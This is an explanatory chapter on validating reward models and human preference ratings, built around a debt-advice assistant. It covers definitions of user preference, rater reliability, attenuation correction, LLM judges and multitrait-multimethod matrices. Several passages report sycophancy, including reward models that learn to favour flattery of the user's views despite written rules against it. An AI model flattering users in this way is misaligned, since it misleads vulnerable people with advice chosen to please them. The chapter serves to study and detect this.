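The researchers' expectations also didn't cover every case they had worried about at the start. When a user quotes a tweet and adds a comment, the final model puts the probability of value at 1.0, even though people also quote tweets to attack them.

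Milli and colleagues considered all five kinds of evidence in the *Standards* and named tests that would have been harder to pass. One was to survey users about which content they valued and compare their answers with the model's estimates. Another was to use the measure to choose notifications and see whether more people complained or left. They ran neither test, and they describe assessing such a measure as an ongoing process.

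## Deciding what "what people want" is to mean

To survey users about what they value, as Milli and colleagues suggested, a company first has to decide what to ask. Someone who has just opened a notification may think differently of it a week later, and either judgment could count as what that person values. Political scientists run into the same difficulty when they measure democracy, and in 2001 Robert Adcock and David Collier worked out a way to deal with it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted their scheme for AI systems. It has four levels, shown here for the debt company:

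| Level | In the debt example |
|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people associate with the word | "Useful" advice might save money, calm someone down, keep creditors away, or leave the decision to the person asking |
| Systematized concept: an explicit definition, tied to things somebody can observe | A written statement of which of these count, and how they would show |
| Measurement instruments | The instructions to raters, the rule for combining their ratings, the reward model |
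| Measurements | The scores |

The scheme separates arguments about the definition from arguments about the instruments. People in debt and their counsellors can debate what "useful" should cover without knowing how anyone trains a network. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, relied on crowdworkers who had only a loose definition, so they had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. The debt company makes raters do the same if it asks them which answer is "more helpful" without defining the term.

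### Five meanings of "want"

Take again the woman who can't make her minimum card payment. Answer A sends her to the card company and a free counsellor, and answer B praises her and explains how to get a payday loan. Suppose that the loan is for 100 dollars, with a fee of 15 dollars for every two weeks, and that if she follows answer A she pays the card company one late fee of 30 dollars. With some further invented details, five reasonable meanings of "what she wants" rank the answers like this:

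| Meaning | How the company would find out | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice at the moment | She picks one on first reading | B, which is kinder |
| Stated preference | She wrote when signing up that she wanted no new loans | A |
| Preference after reflection | She chooses a day later with the costs in front of her, expecting to repay the loan on payday | B, at 15 dollars against 30 |
| Welfare | The company follows her for three months, in which her employer cuts her hours and she renews the loan five times | A, at 30 dollars against 90 |
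| A group's collective judgment | People with debts discuss such cases and vote on the advice to give | A, because many of them have renewed such loans |

Choices made in the moment are the easiest to collect, and most reward models learn from something close to them. They are also the most easily swayed by flattery. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity in Adaptive AI* (2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human preference data tend to favour answers that match the user's views over accurate ones. What people say in advance is less exposed to flattery, but they say it before they know the situation. The woman may not have meant to rule out a loan for one week.

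Her preference after reflection is probably closest to what a good adviser would respect. But the company has to decide how long she reflects, what she learns and who explains it to her, and a gloomier explanation might lead her to a different choice. In this example, her reflection also relied on a forecast that turned out wrong. Measuring her welfare would reveal the mistake, but only afterwards, and somebody would have to decide what counts as doing well. A measure in dollars would ignore how much she dreaded phoning the card company. Collective judgment seems better suited to general rules, such as whether the assistant should ever explain how to get a payday loan, than to individual cases, because a majority can easily overrule somebody whose circumstances are unusual.

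A company can use different meanings for different purposes, as long as it says which one a given score is supposed to capture.

### Writing the definition down

Suppose the debt company decides that "what people want" means what they would choose on reflection. It might then define one answer as more useful than another if the person who asked would choose it a day later, after seeing what each course of action would probably cost and what could go wrong.

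This still leaves out whose questions count and what a rater sees. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) recommends writing every measurement task as "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]" and defining all four parts. The debt company could measure the average usefulness of answers, each read with its question, across the questions people send in an ordinary month.

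A mistake in any part can spoil the result. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a search assistant that sometimes stereotypes people. A sample of questions designed to provoke bad answers would vastly overestimate how often ordinary users see stereotypes. In the debt example, the instances are more likely to be the problem. If the woman's message doesn't mention when she gets paid, no rater can tell whether the loan will cost her 15 dollars or 90. The company could have the assistant ask her, or it could define usefulness as an average over everybody who might have sent the same message. Those are different objectives, and under the second the assistant might score well by recommending answer A to a woman who would be better off with B.

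Nobody can wait a day for every rating, so the definition also needs *indicators*, which are features that raters can observe and record. Raters might give each answer 0 to 3 points on each of three indicators: getting the costs right, proposing a step the person can take this week, and being easy to understand. The company then has to decide how to combine the points. Suppose one answer gets 2, 1 and 2 points and another gets 0, 3 and 3. The second wins by 6 to 5 if the company adds the points, but the first wins by 1 to 0 if it takes the lowest of the three. Taking the lowest, or something like it, fits the definition better, because a person who had seen the real costs would be unlikely to choose an answer that got them badly wrong, however clearly it was written.

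### Showing the definition to the people it concerns

Before it builds any instruments, the company can find out whether other people accept its definition. Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, did this for "erasure", a harm that AI systems can do to social groups. They started from a definition by Corvi and colleagues, in which erasure is roughly speech that treats people as more alike than they are, in a way that takes power from a group and strengthens a harmful social hierarchy. The definition came with twelve patterns, such as conflating two groups or denying that a group has suffered.

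Nguyen and colleagues ran six two-hour workshops in New York, with 23 participants in all. Participants first described their own experiences, said what they thought erasure was, and wrote down examples. They then sorted prepared statements into erasure, other harm and no harm. The researchers showed them the definition and the list only after this, and the workshops finished with a discussion of longer scenarios involving AI systems.

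Participants largely agreed with the core of the definition. They gave no examples of several patterns, such as threatening to exclude a group, but accepted them as erasure when they saw them on the list. That agreement is fairly weak evidence, because people who read the definition tended to say it looked reasonable. Nguyen and colleagues advise anyone running such a workshop to ask directly what is missing or unclear.

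The disagreements were more informative. Participants thought that limiting an event to women was exclusion, not erasure, but they changed their verdict when the announcement also told trans women to make their own spaces instead of "invading ours". Some counted it as erasure when a group wasn't credited for something it had created, such as mahjong repackaged for white buyers as an original creation. Others worried about patterns that can't be seen in a single answer. A system's love story about a heterosexual couple may be harmless on its own, but one participant said that a hundred in a row would be erasure.

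Nguyen and colleagues therefore proposed adding the failure to recognise cultural contributions to the list and extending the definition to patterns across many answers. They did not build or revise an instrument, so it is unknown whether the changes would improve any measurements. The participants had no authority over the definition. They also leaned liberal, and 17 of the 23 were between 25 and 34, which matters because the concept is politically contested.

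Nguyen and colleagues recommend that similar exercises elsewhere include at least three of the activities: describing experiences, sorting examples, and reviewing the definition. People in debt could describe advice that helped or hurt them and then sort borderline answers. They might well raise a problem like the one with the love stories. An assistant could give a thousand people answers that are each defensible but all point to the same lender. A reward model that scores one answer at a time can't detect this, so the company would need a separate measure.

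### Fixing predictions in advance

A definition of "what people want" should have consequences that could turn out false. The company can write down these consequences, and the results that would count against the reward model, before it sees any scores. Milli and colleagues instead revised their Twitter model until it met their expectations.

A prediction is a better test of an explanation when the rival explanation predicts something different. Suppose the company thinks its score is equally likely to track usefulness or flattery, and it predicts that users will complain less about high-scoring answers. Suppose also that this result has a 90 percent chance if the score tracks usefulness and an 80 percent chance if it tracks flattery, since flattered people rarely complain. Seeing the result would then raise the probability of usefulness only from 50 to 53 percent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)). A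 result that was just as likely under usefulness but had only a 10 percent chance under flattery would raise it to 90 percent.

With this in mind, the company might write:

| Test | Prediction if the score tracks usefulness | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Users choose between two answers a day later, with the costs in view | They choose the higher-scoring answer in at least 70 percent of pairs | Under 60 percent |
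| Staff add a sentence of praise to some answers, and correct a wrong cost in others | Praise raises the score less than a quarter as much as the correction | Praise raises it as much or more |
| The reward model scores the same warning after the user says she likes the idea of a loan, and after she says she dislikes it | Little difference | The warning scores clearly lower when she likes the idea |

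The exact thresholds are a matter of judgment, and a result between them would be largely inconclusive. But the company can't move them afterwards without somebody noticing. The second test compares two changes in score because the size of a single change means little on a scale with no fixed unit.

The third test adapts one from *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), in which language models rated the same text after the user had said they liked or disliked it. The paper also reports a result that counts against an objective. The researchers had the language model Gemma judge answers by Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. They then fitted a reward model that gives each of several named qualities its own weight. The weight on sycophancy came out positive, so a written rule against flattery does not guarantee a score that penalises it. The researchers could see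 the fault because sycophancy had its own named weight, and they suggest that a developer could restrict in advance which weights may be positive.

The rival quality needs a definition as well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals it, and scores from 0 to 1 how strongly an answer endorses the user's stance. By this definition, an assistant is sycophantic if it agrees with a user that a payday loan is the cheapest option when it isn't. Excessive praise for a sensible repayment plan doesn't count, so a company that also worries about empty praise would have to define and measure that separately.

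It would also be a mistake to predict that usefulness is unrelated to warmth, because a frightened person may act on advice only if it is kind. Wallach and colleagues make a similar point about text that demeans social groups. Such text is often hostile, so a measure of it should be related to a measure of hostility but not nearly identical to it. What counts as contamination therefore depends on how the quality being measured is defined. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader quality that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power".

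When a prediction fails, either the definition or the instrument may be at fault. Wallach and colleagues suggest testing the prediction again with another instrument built on the same definition. For example, people could apply the debt company's definition by hand. If their ratings pass the tests and the reward model's scores fail, the reward model is probably at fault. If both fail, the company should suspect the definition, though both instruments could be bad.

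### Whether there is a fact to find

All this assumes that usefulness, as defined, exists. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) make that assumption part of their definition of validity in *The Concept of Validity*. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. If the woman would choose differently depending on which counsellor explained the costs to her, she may have no settled preference after reflection, in which case the company has nothing to measure under its definition.

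Borsboom and colleagues also want testers to study how the attribute affects the scores, instead of how the scores relate to other attributes. In the debt example, if useful answers happen to be long, a reward model that responds only to length will produce scores that correlate with usefulness, even though usefulness has no effect on them. To check for this, the company could take a good answer and make the stated cost of the loan wrong, while keeping the length and tone the same. If raters still choose the answer as often as before, usefulness isn't affecting their choices. If they choose it less often but the reward model's score doesn't change, the model has failed to learn from them.

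Messick, by contrast, shares the view of the *Standards* that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores for a stated use, not to the test itself. Michael Kane, another testing theorist, recommends writing out the intended interpretation and use as an argument and checking each step. For the debt company, the steps might be that raters choose what users would choose after a day's reflection, that the reward model reproduces those choices, that it also does so for new questions, and that an assistant trained on the score will still give answers users would choose. A company that uses the score only to sort drafts for a counsellor can leave out the last step. Messick also lets a tester do without some kinds of evidence, such as long-term outcomes, if the remaining evidence makes a compelling case.

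This approach lets the company proceed before anyone has settled whether usefulness is a real attribute. But a company with poor evidence can fall back on the claim that the score shows which answers raters like, which is easy to support, and then keep using the score as if it measured usefulness. That is harder to do if the company has to address the question Borsboom and colleagues ask, which is whether usefulness itself affects the score. But their definition doesn't help the company decide whether an imperfect score is good enough for sorting drafts.

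Some writers on AI alignment doubt that there is any lasting set of values to learn. For example, it is usually fine to leave a party early, but not if it's your sister's bachelorette party, and some further detail could overturn that rule too. On this view, a value is right only for the situation at hand, and an AI system should learn to find the right one each time. Several existing proposals suggest how it could do this.

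Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, who study the foundations of utilitarianism, start from the problem that nobody can compare two people's satisfaction on a common scale. Suppose the woman wants to keep the car and her husband wants to sell it to pay off the card. She thinks she has twice as much at stake as he does, and he thinks she has half as much. They take turns moving toward each other's estimate until both say she has 1.25 times as much at stake, and they keep the car. If they had agreed on 0.8, they would have sold it. Narens and Skyrms treat the outcome as a convention that could have gone the other way.

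When a person's values change over their life, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew would weigh the views of their past, present and future selves. Suppose the woman's selves, in that order, give the loan 2, 9 and 1 points and going without it 6, 3 and 7. With equal weights, going without wins by 5.3 to 4.0. With 80 percent of the weight on the present self and 10 percent on each of the others, the loan wins by 7.5 to 3.7. Pettigrew would give more weight to past selves who made sacrifices and to future selves who share more of the present outlook, but he offers no formula for the weights.

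Abram Demski, an AI-safety researcher, proposes a procedure in which no standard is final. People supply several starting pools of question-answering systems and a way to rank each pool. Systems drawn from one pool then rank those in another, and the best-ranked form a new pool. This repeats until the pools stop changing, though anyone can add another round later.

A tester who accepts such a view has no fixed list of values to check against, so they have to examine the procedure instead. They need to check whether the result would change if the woman and her husband had started from different estimates, and whether anyone can defend the weights. Agreement at the end proves little, because Demski's pools could settle on an error they all shared from the start, and a husband may give in because he is tired of arguing.

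There could still be a fact about what people value in the party example, since a function of the whole situation can recommend leaving one party early and staying at another. But the example does suggest that short rules will fail, and that a score tested in one set of circumstances may be wrong in the next. Wallach and colleagues, who don't rely on any such view of values, also tell testers to recheck an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context. For example, if a new law capped the payday lender's fee at 5 dollars, six fees would come to 30 dollars, the same as the late fee, and the debt company would have to ask again whether answer A was better.

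## Checking that the human judgments are stable

A cap on lenders' fees would give people a good reason to judge answer A differently. But people also change their judgments when nothing relevant has changed. The woman with the credit card might choose answer A on Monday and answer B on Thursday, even though the costs are the same. If many users do this, even a perfect reward model will do poorly when the company compares it with their choices.

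The company predicted that users who choose a day later will pick the higher-scoring answer in at least 70 percent of pairs, and it agreed to count a result under 60 percent against the reward model. Suppose each user has a settled preference but, through haste or confusion, chooses in line with it only 55 percent of the time. A perfect reward model would predict only 55 percent of the choices correctly and fail the test. The company could detect this problem by showing the same users the same pairs twice, since they would make the same choice both times for only about half the pairs (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505). For a perfect model to reach 70 percent, users would have to repeat their choice on at least 58 percent of pairs (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

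### The correction for attenuation

When people rate answers on a scale, say from 0 to 100, there is a formula for how much their instability lowers a correlation. The psychologist Charles Spearman published it in 1904. It treats each rating as the sum of two parts. The stable part is the average rating that the person would give the answer over many occasions. The rest is an error that changes from one occasion to the next and has nothing to do with anything else. The variance of the ratings is then the variance of the stable part plus the variance of the errors, and the reliability is the stable part's share of the total:

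reliability = variance of stable part / variance of ratings.

Asking for the same ratings twice lets us estimate their reliability, the share of their variance that is stable. The errors on the two occasions are unrelated, so the covariance between the two sets of ratings is the variance of the stable part. Dividing this covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, which here is the variance of the ratings, gives the correlation. The correlation between the two occasions therefore equals the reliability.

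Now compare the ratings with the reward model's scores. The errors add nothing to the covariance between them, but they do make the ratings more spread out, so the correlation shrinks. The standard deviation of the stable part is the standard deviation of the ratings times the square root of their reliability, and the same goes for the scores. Therefore

observed r = r between the stable parts × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of scores).

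Psychologists call this shrinkage *attenuation*. Dividing by the square root undoes it:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of ratings × reliability of scores).

Suppose the stable part of the ratings and the errors each have a variance of 200. The reliability of the ratings is then 200/400, or 0.5. A reward model that gives an answer the same score every time has a reliability of 1. If its scores also match the stable part exactly, their correlation with the ratings is √(0.5 × 1), or about 0.71. A company that didn't know this might reject a perfect reward model because 0.71 looked mediocre. If the company averages each person's ratings of each answer over four occasions, the error variance falls to 50, the reliability rises to 0.8, and a perfect reward model's correlation with the averaged ratings can reach about 0.89.

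Unstable ratings can also make a bad objective look better. Suppose the stable parts of the usefulness ratings and of some separate ratings of flattery correlate at 0.8, and both sets of ratings have a reliability of 0.5. The company will observe a correlation of only 0.4 and may conclude that flattery hardly affects its raters. A table of correlations between several measures therefore needs the correction in every cell, including those the company hopes will be low.

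The correction removes only the errors that change between occasions. If a rater is swayed by flattery both times, the effect of the flattery remains as part of the stable judgment. If raters remember their first answers, the company will overestimate their reliability and correct too little. If it underestimates their reliability, the corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible. For example, an observed correlation of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.3 give 1.10. The reward model is still trained on the uncorrected ratings.

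### Five checks and the faults they find

Political scientists and psychologists have studied unstable answers since the 1960s, and Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to the ratings that train AI systems. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions, given months apart, were often only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and answered anyway, giving what is called a *non-attitude*. Later work suggested that people who do care about a question often form their answer on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, which is called a *constructed preference*. For example, people respond differently to a 90 percent survival rate and a 10 percent mortality rate, and some choose one gamble over another but then put a higher price on the one they rejected.

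A constructed preference still carries some information, whereas a non-attitude reflects no preference that a model could learn. If the woman chooses answer A in three quarters of the situations where the company asks her, she has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the company could reasonably train on it.

The company can look for these and other faults with five checks:

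| Check | In the debt example | Fault it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat an item later | The same pair of answers a week later | Non-attitudes, careless rating |
| Reword it | The user's message in other words, with the same facts | Preferences constructed from the wording |
| Reverse the order | Answer B first instead of answer A | A habit of picking whichever comes first |
| Compare items that tap the same value | A payday loan, a second credit card, a pawnshop loan | No coherent view about borrowing to pay debts |
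| Compare groups of raters | Former debtors and students rate the same answers | Different readings of "useful" |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to catch a rater who chooses at random, but not to rank careful raters, because someone who agrees with herself 80 percent of the time could easily match on anywhere from 13 to 19 of 20 repeats. The repeats add little to the cost. If five people each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a bill of $5,000.

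The company also has to allow for agreement by chance. A rater who marks nine answers in ten as acceptable at random, without reading them, will agree with himself 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A common remedy is Cohen's kappa, which divides the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For an observed agreement of 85 percent, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.17, which is poor. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, criticise developers for not correcting for chance when they check language models that rate answers.

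Rewording a question takes more skill, because the new version must keep the same substance. Asking whether an answer is "accurate and complete" instead of "accurate" adds a criterion, so a different rating would not show that the rater's judgment is unstable. Comparing answers to different questions about the same value requires similar care. A rater who opposes payday loans but accepts a pawnshop loan may be inconsistent, or may have noticed that a pawnshop borrower who defaults loses only the pawned item.

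The first four checks don't detect raters who misread the question in the same way every time. Somebody who always takes "useful" to mean "comforting" will give the same answer next week, in any wording and either order. To compare groups, the company needs *measurement invariance*, which means that a question measures the same thing in each group. Statisticians test for it by matching people from two groups who give similar ratings overall, then looking for items on which the matched people still differ. If former debtors and students agree about most answers but former debtors rate the warm, vague ones 30 points higher, the two groups may be defining "useful" differently.

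Groups of raters may disagree because they define warmth differently, or they may share a definition and disagree about how much warmth helps. The statistics can't settle which explanation is right. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they reached their judgments. If the groups read the instructions differently, the company would have to rewrite them, but better instructions won't remove the disagreement if the groups want different things from an adviser.

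### Two data sets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two existing collections of ratings. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for an AI system to fulfil various requests. The researchers used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points, as they did for 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent).

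These figures are hard to interpret. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had the same answer as well as the same prompt. In the other 71, people may have been right to give different ratings. The rate also depends on how the pairs are counted, since an appendix reports a rate of 55 percent across about 44,000 pairs in PRISM at the same similarity threshold. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 pairs are requests that the researchers thought people should rate differently, such as a milder and a more graphic request for a story about animal cruelty.

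The remaining 281 are a better test because they come from three pairs of requests that the researchers judged to mean the same thing. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

The ratings show two different problems. The reactor requests averaged 80 and 65, so one wording sounded worse to people in general, and collecting more ratings would not remove the gap. Two requests about finding weaknesses in an app averaged 48 and 49, yet 22 percent of people rated them more than 30 points apart. These swings went in both directions and cancelled out, so a company that looked only at averages would miss them. However, nobody in PluriHarms rated the same wording twice, so some of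 these swings might have occurred even if the wording had not changed.

To find out what lay behind the inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues went back to PRISM and kept only the 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were all the same. The ratings in these cases differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers sorted them by hand:

| Category | Cases | Example |
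|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 from one person |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Fault in the measurement | 4 | A chatbot merely repeated the question, and got 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A chatbot's agreement with a political opinion got 63 and 85 |

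They then asked whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict. PluriHarms has too few repeated items for this, so they used another measure. They sorted the requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each person, they then divided how much the ratings varied within a theme by how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings are no more alike within a theme than across themes. People with ratios below the median rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than people with ratios above it. The correlation between a person's ratio and average rating was −0.65.

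If the company dropped the less consistent half of its raters, the overall average would move by about 6.6 points, half of the 13.2-point gap between the two halves. The claim that removing inconsistent raters shifts the average by 13 points is based on the full gap.

The ratio may also depend on how people use the rating scale. Suppose two people rate five privacy requests of increasing seriousness. One gives 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and the other gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The variance is 20 for the first person and 1,000 for the second. If both have a variance of 1,000 across random sets of requests, their ratios are 0.02 and 1. The second person seems to rate at random, though he has ranked the requests in order of seriousness and might give the same ratings next week. The first seems very consistent because her ratings are bunched at the top of the scale. Strict raters reach the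 top more often, which could explain at least part of the link between consistency and severity.

The researchers also report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. They simulated this by repeatedly drawing five raters and counting a request as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Removing any half of the raters would probably change some close verdicts, so a fair comparison would also remove a random half.

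### Other explanations

Raters may be inconsistent because they weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and that it varies with content and wording. But a rater can pass an attention check and still rush through a greeting, and 18 of the 44 repeated cases were greetings, thanks and the like. In those cases, a careless rating looks the same as one with no opinion behind it. The company could try to separate the two by adding a "can't judge" button, which raters with no opinion would have more reason to press than raters who weren't reading. The difference matters because better pay and shorter sessions might reduce carelessness, but they can't give raters an opinion about a greeting.

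The sorting by hand is weak evidence about why ratings changed. The researchers classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content, so their finding that all 18 generic exchanges were non-attitudes follows almost directly from the rule. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. They also looked only at ratings that had changed, so the 57 percent classed as non-attitudes is a share of the inconsistent cases and does not show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

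The company would need to run these checks even if it used a richer model of noise. The Bradley-Terry formula can be extended to give each rater their own error rate and each item its own difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues object that this treats non-attitudes and constructed preferences as more or less noise, when a non-attitude should be excluded and a constructed preference calls for better questions. They add that the errors lean towards leniency, which ordinary noise models handle badly. A model can also include a leniency term for each rater, but it would need repeated and reworded items to tell leniency, noise and sensitivity to wording apart.

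Ghafouri and colleagues did not show that using these checks to filter or reweight ratings improves the reward model, and they call this an open question. Filtering could easily do harm. A rater who always chooses the more flattering answer is perfectly stable, while one who weighs the costs of a loan against the fear of phoning a creditor may waver. If the company keeps only stable raters, it may keep more who choose flattery. It also could not identify unstable raters in advance, because age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio.

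The evidence shows that some people give very different ratings to identical answers, and that wording can shift a whole group's ratings. The company would do better to measure how often this happens with its own raters than to use a rate from PRISM. It could then train one reward model on all the ratings and another on the filtered ones, and test which better predicts what users choose after a day's reflection.

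### When more than one rating is reasonable

Some apparent instability comes from the form of the question. Suppose a rater thinks answers A and B are equally good but has to choose one. If she picks at random each time, she will contradict herself on about half the repeats, even though her opinion hasn't changed. If she could mark both as acceptable, she would give the same response every time.

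In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study how this affects the choice of an automated judge, a language model that rates answers in place of people. Developers usually choose the judge that agrees most with human ratings, and they usually collect those ratings by *forced choice*, in which each rater must select a single option. The alternative is a *response set*, in which the rater selects every option that could reasonably apply.

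Forced choice loses information. Suppose the debt company asks raters whether an answer pushes the user towards a loan. The answer explains the costs fairly but also names a lender, so some raters think that either "yes" or "no" is reasonable. If half of these raters say "yes" when forced to choose, very different opinions produce the same result:

| Only "yes" is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Say "yes" when forced | Accept "yes" |
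|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% | 35% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| 0% | 70% | 30% | 35% | 70% |

If the company holds back any answer for which at least half of raters accept "yes", it should send this one in the first case and hold it back in the other two. It can't tell from the forced choices which case it is in. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people choose, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is fully specified. Adding a "maybe" option, with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, would fully specify the task.

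The loss affects the choice of judge because people and language models may choose differently when they would accept either answer. Suppose that, in the second row of the table, the 30 percent who accept either answer all say "no" when forced to choose, so only 20 percent say "yes". One automated judge, asked many times, has exactly the same response sets as people but says "yes" when in doubt, so it says "yes" 50 percent of the time. A second judge never accepts both answers and says "yes" 20 percent of the time. The second judge matches people perfectly on forced choices, but it accepts "yes" only 20 percent of the time, so it would send the answer. The first judge would hold the answer back, as people would.

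Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They collected both forced choices and response sets from the models on each task. They then selected judges by various measures of agreement with people and checked how well those judges decided which outputs to block and estimated what share of outputs had some property. Judges selected on forced choices did as much as 31 percent worse than judges selected on response sets.

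The human half of the comparison was partly hypothetical because the existing data sets contained only forced choices. The researchers had to assume how often a person who chose the negative option, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one, and they tried a range of values taken from the language models' behaviour. The 31 percent is therefore the worst result under assumptions that may not hold for real raters. The assumed values don't affect the proof that forced choices lose information or the finding that language models differ in how they resolve uncertainty.

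A company that already has thousands of forced choices can still use them. In the experiments, a sample of 100 items rated both ways was enough to estimate how people turn response sets into single choices, and judges selected with this estimate did almost as well as those selected with full response sets. The method works only for questions with a fixed list of options, not for ratings from 0 to 100. Considering every option may also take raters longer.

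Automated judges need a retest too, because *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that they give inconsistent scores when they rate the same text again. If the debt company's human ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the judge's scores have a reliability of 0.8, the correlation between them can't be expected to exceed √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.63, even if the stable parts of the two sets of scores agree perfectly. Running the judge four times and averaging its scores would raise this limit only to 0.69, because most of the instability is in the human ratings.

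## Testing agreement with related measures and separation from unrelated ones

Consistent ratings can still measure the wrong thing, such as how much the raters enjoy flattery. The debt company can test whether the reward model's scores measure usefulness by comparing them with other measures. If they do, the scores should agree with usefulness measured in some other way (convergent evidence) and agree less with measures of something else (discriminant evidence).

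The company needs both because a correlation can come from the measurement method. Some people tick the high end of every scale on a questionnaire, whatever the question. They will seem both very anxious and very depressed, so the two scores will correlate even if anxiety and depression are unrelated. Psychologists call this *method variance*, which is variation in scores that comes from the measurement method rather than the quality being measured.

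### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two qualities by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Trochim explains in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that they did this partly to give researchers a practical procedure. An older idea, that a construct gets its meaning from all its relations to other constructs, had not included such a procedure.

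The methods should differ as much as possible, because two questionnaires filled in by the same person are both affected by that person's habits. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* gives ratings by parents, peers and teachers as an example.

For the debt company, the two qualities are usefulness and flattery, and the two methods are the reward model and a delayed survey. The company trains the reward model to give a second number for flattery, using raters' judgments of which answer flatters the user more. In the survey, users reread an answer a day later, with the costs in front of them, and rate its usefulness and its flattery from 0 to 100. Suppose both methods cover the same 500 answers and give these correlations:

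| | Model: usefulness | Model: flattery | Survey: usefulness | Survey: flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: usefulness | (0.90) | | | |
| Model: flattery | 0.70 | (0.90) | | |
| Survey: usefulness | 0.45 | 0.25 | (0.50) | |
| Survey: flattery | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.30 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. For the survey, they come from asking the same users twice. For the reward model, the company retrains it on a fresh sample of comparisons and correlates the new scores with the old ones.

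Researchers read such a table by five rules:

- The reliabilities should be the highest figures, since a measure ought to agree with itself better than with anything else.
- The correlations between two measures of the same quality, here 0.45 for usefulness and 0.60 for flattery, should be clearly above zero and reasonably large.
- Each of these should be higher than the figures in its row and column that involve both a different quality and a different method. For usefulness, those are 0.48 and 0.25.
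- Each should also be higher than the correlations between different qualities measured by the same method, here 0.70 and 0.30.
- The qualities should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses. Testing this takes at least three qualities, because two have only one correlation between them.

On these figures, the usefulness score fails this test because it correlates more strongly with flattery in the survey (0.48) than with usefulness in the survey (0.45), and most strongly with the reward model's flattery score (0.70).

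But the survey's usefulness ratings are much less reliable than its flattery ratings, which lowers the first correlation more than the second. The correction for attenuation allows for this:

usefulness: 0.45 / √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67

flattery: 0.48 / √(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.57

Going by users' settled judgments, the score tracks usefulness more closely than flattery. A company that looked only at the raw figures would have concluded the opposite.

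The reversal depends on the usefulness ratings having low reliability. If their reliability were 0.70 instead of 0.50, the two corrected correlations would be equal, so the company has to measure it carefully. With only 500 answers, the margins of error are about ±0.07 for the raw correlations and about ±0.10 and ±0.08 for the corrected ones, so even the corrected gap could be due to chance. Surveying 2,000 answers would halve these margins.

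The score still fails the fourth rule after the correction. The correlation between the reward model's own usefulness and flattery scores rises from 0.70 to 0.78, which is still higher than 0.67. In the survey, the corrected correlation between usefulness and flattery is only 0.47, so the reward model separates the two qualities less well than users do. One possible reason is that both of the model's scores come from the same network and share its quirks, such as a tendency to give long answers high scores for everything. Another is that flattery itself raises the usefulness score. The rules alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

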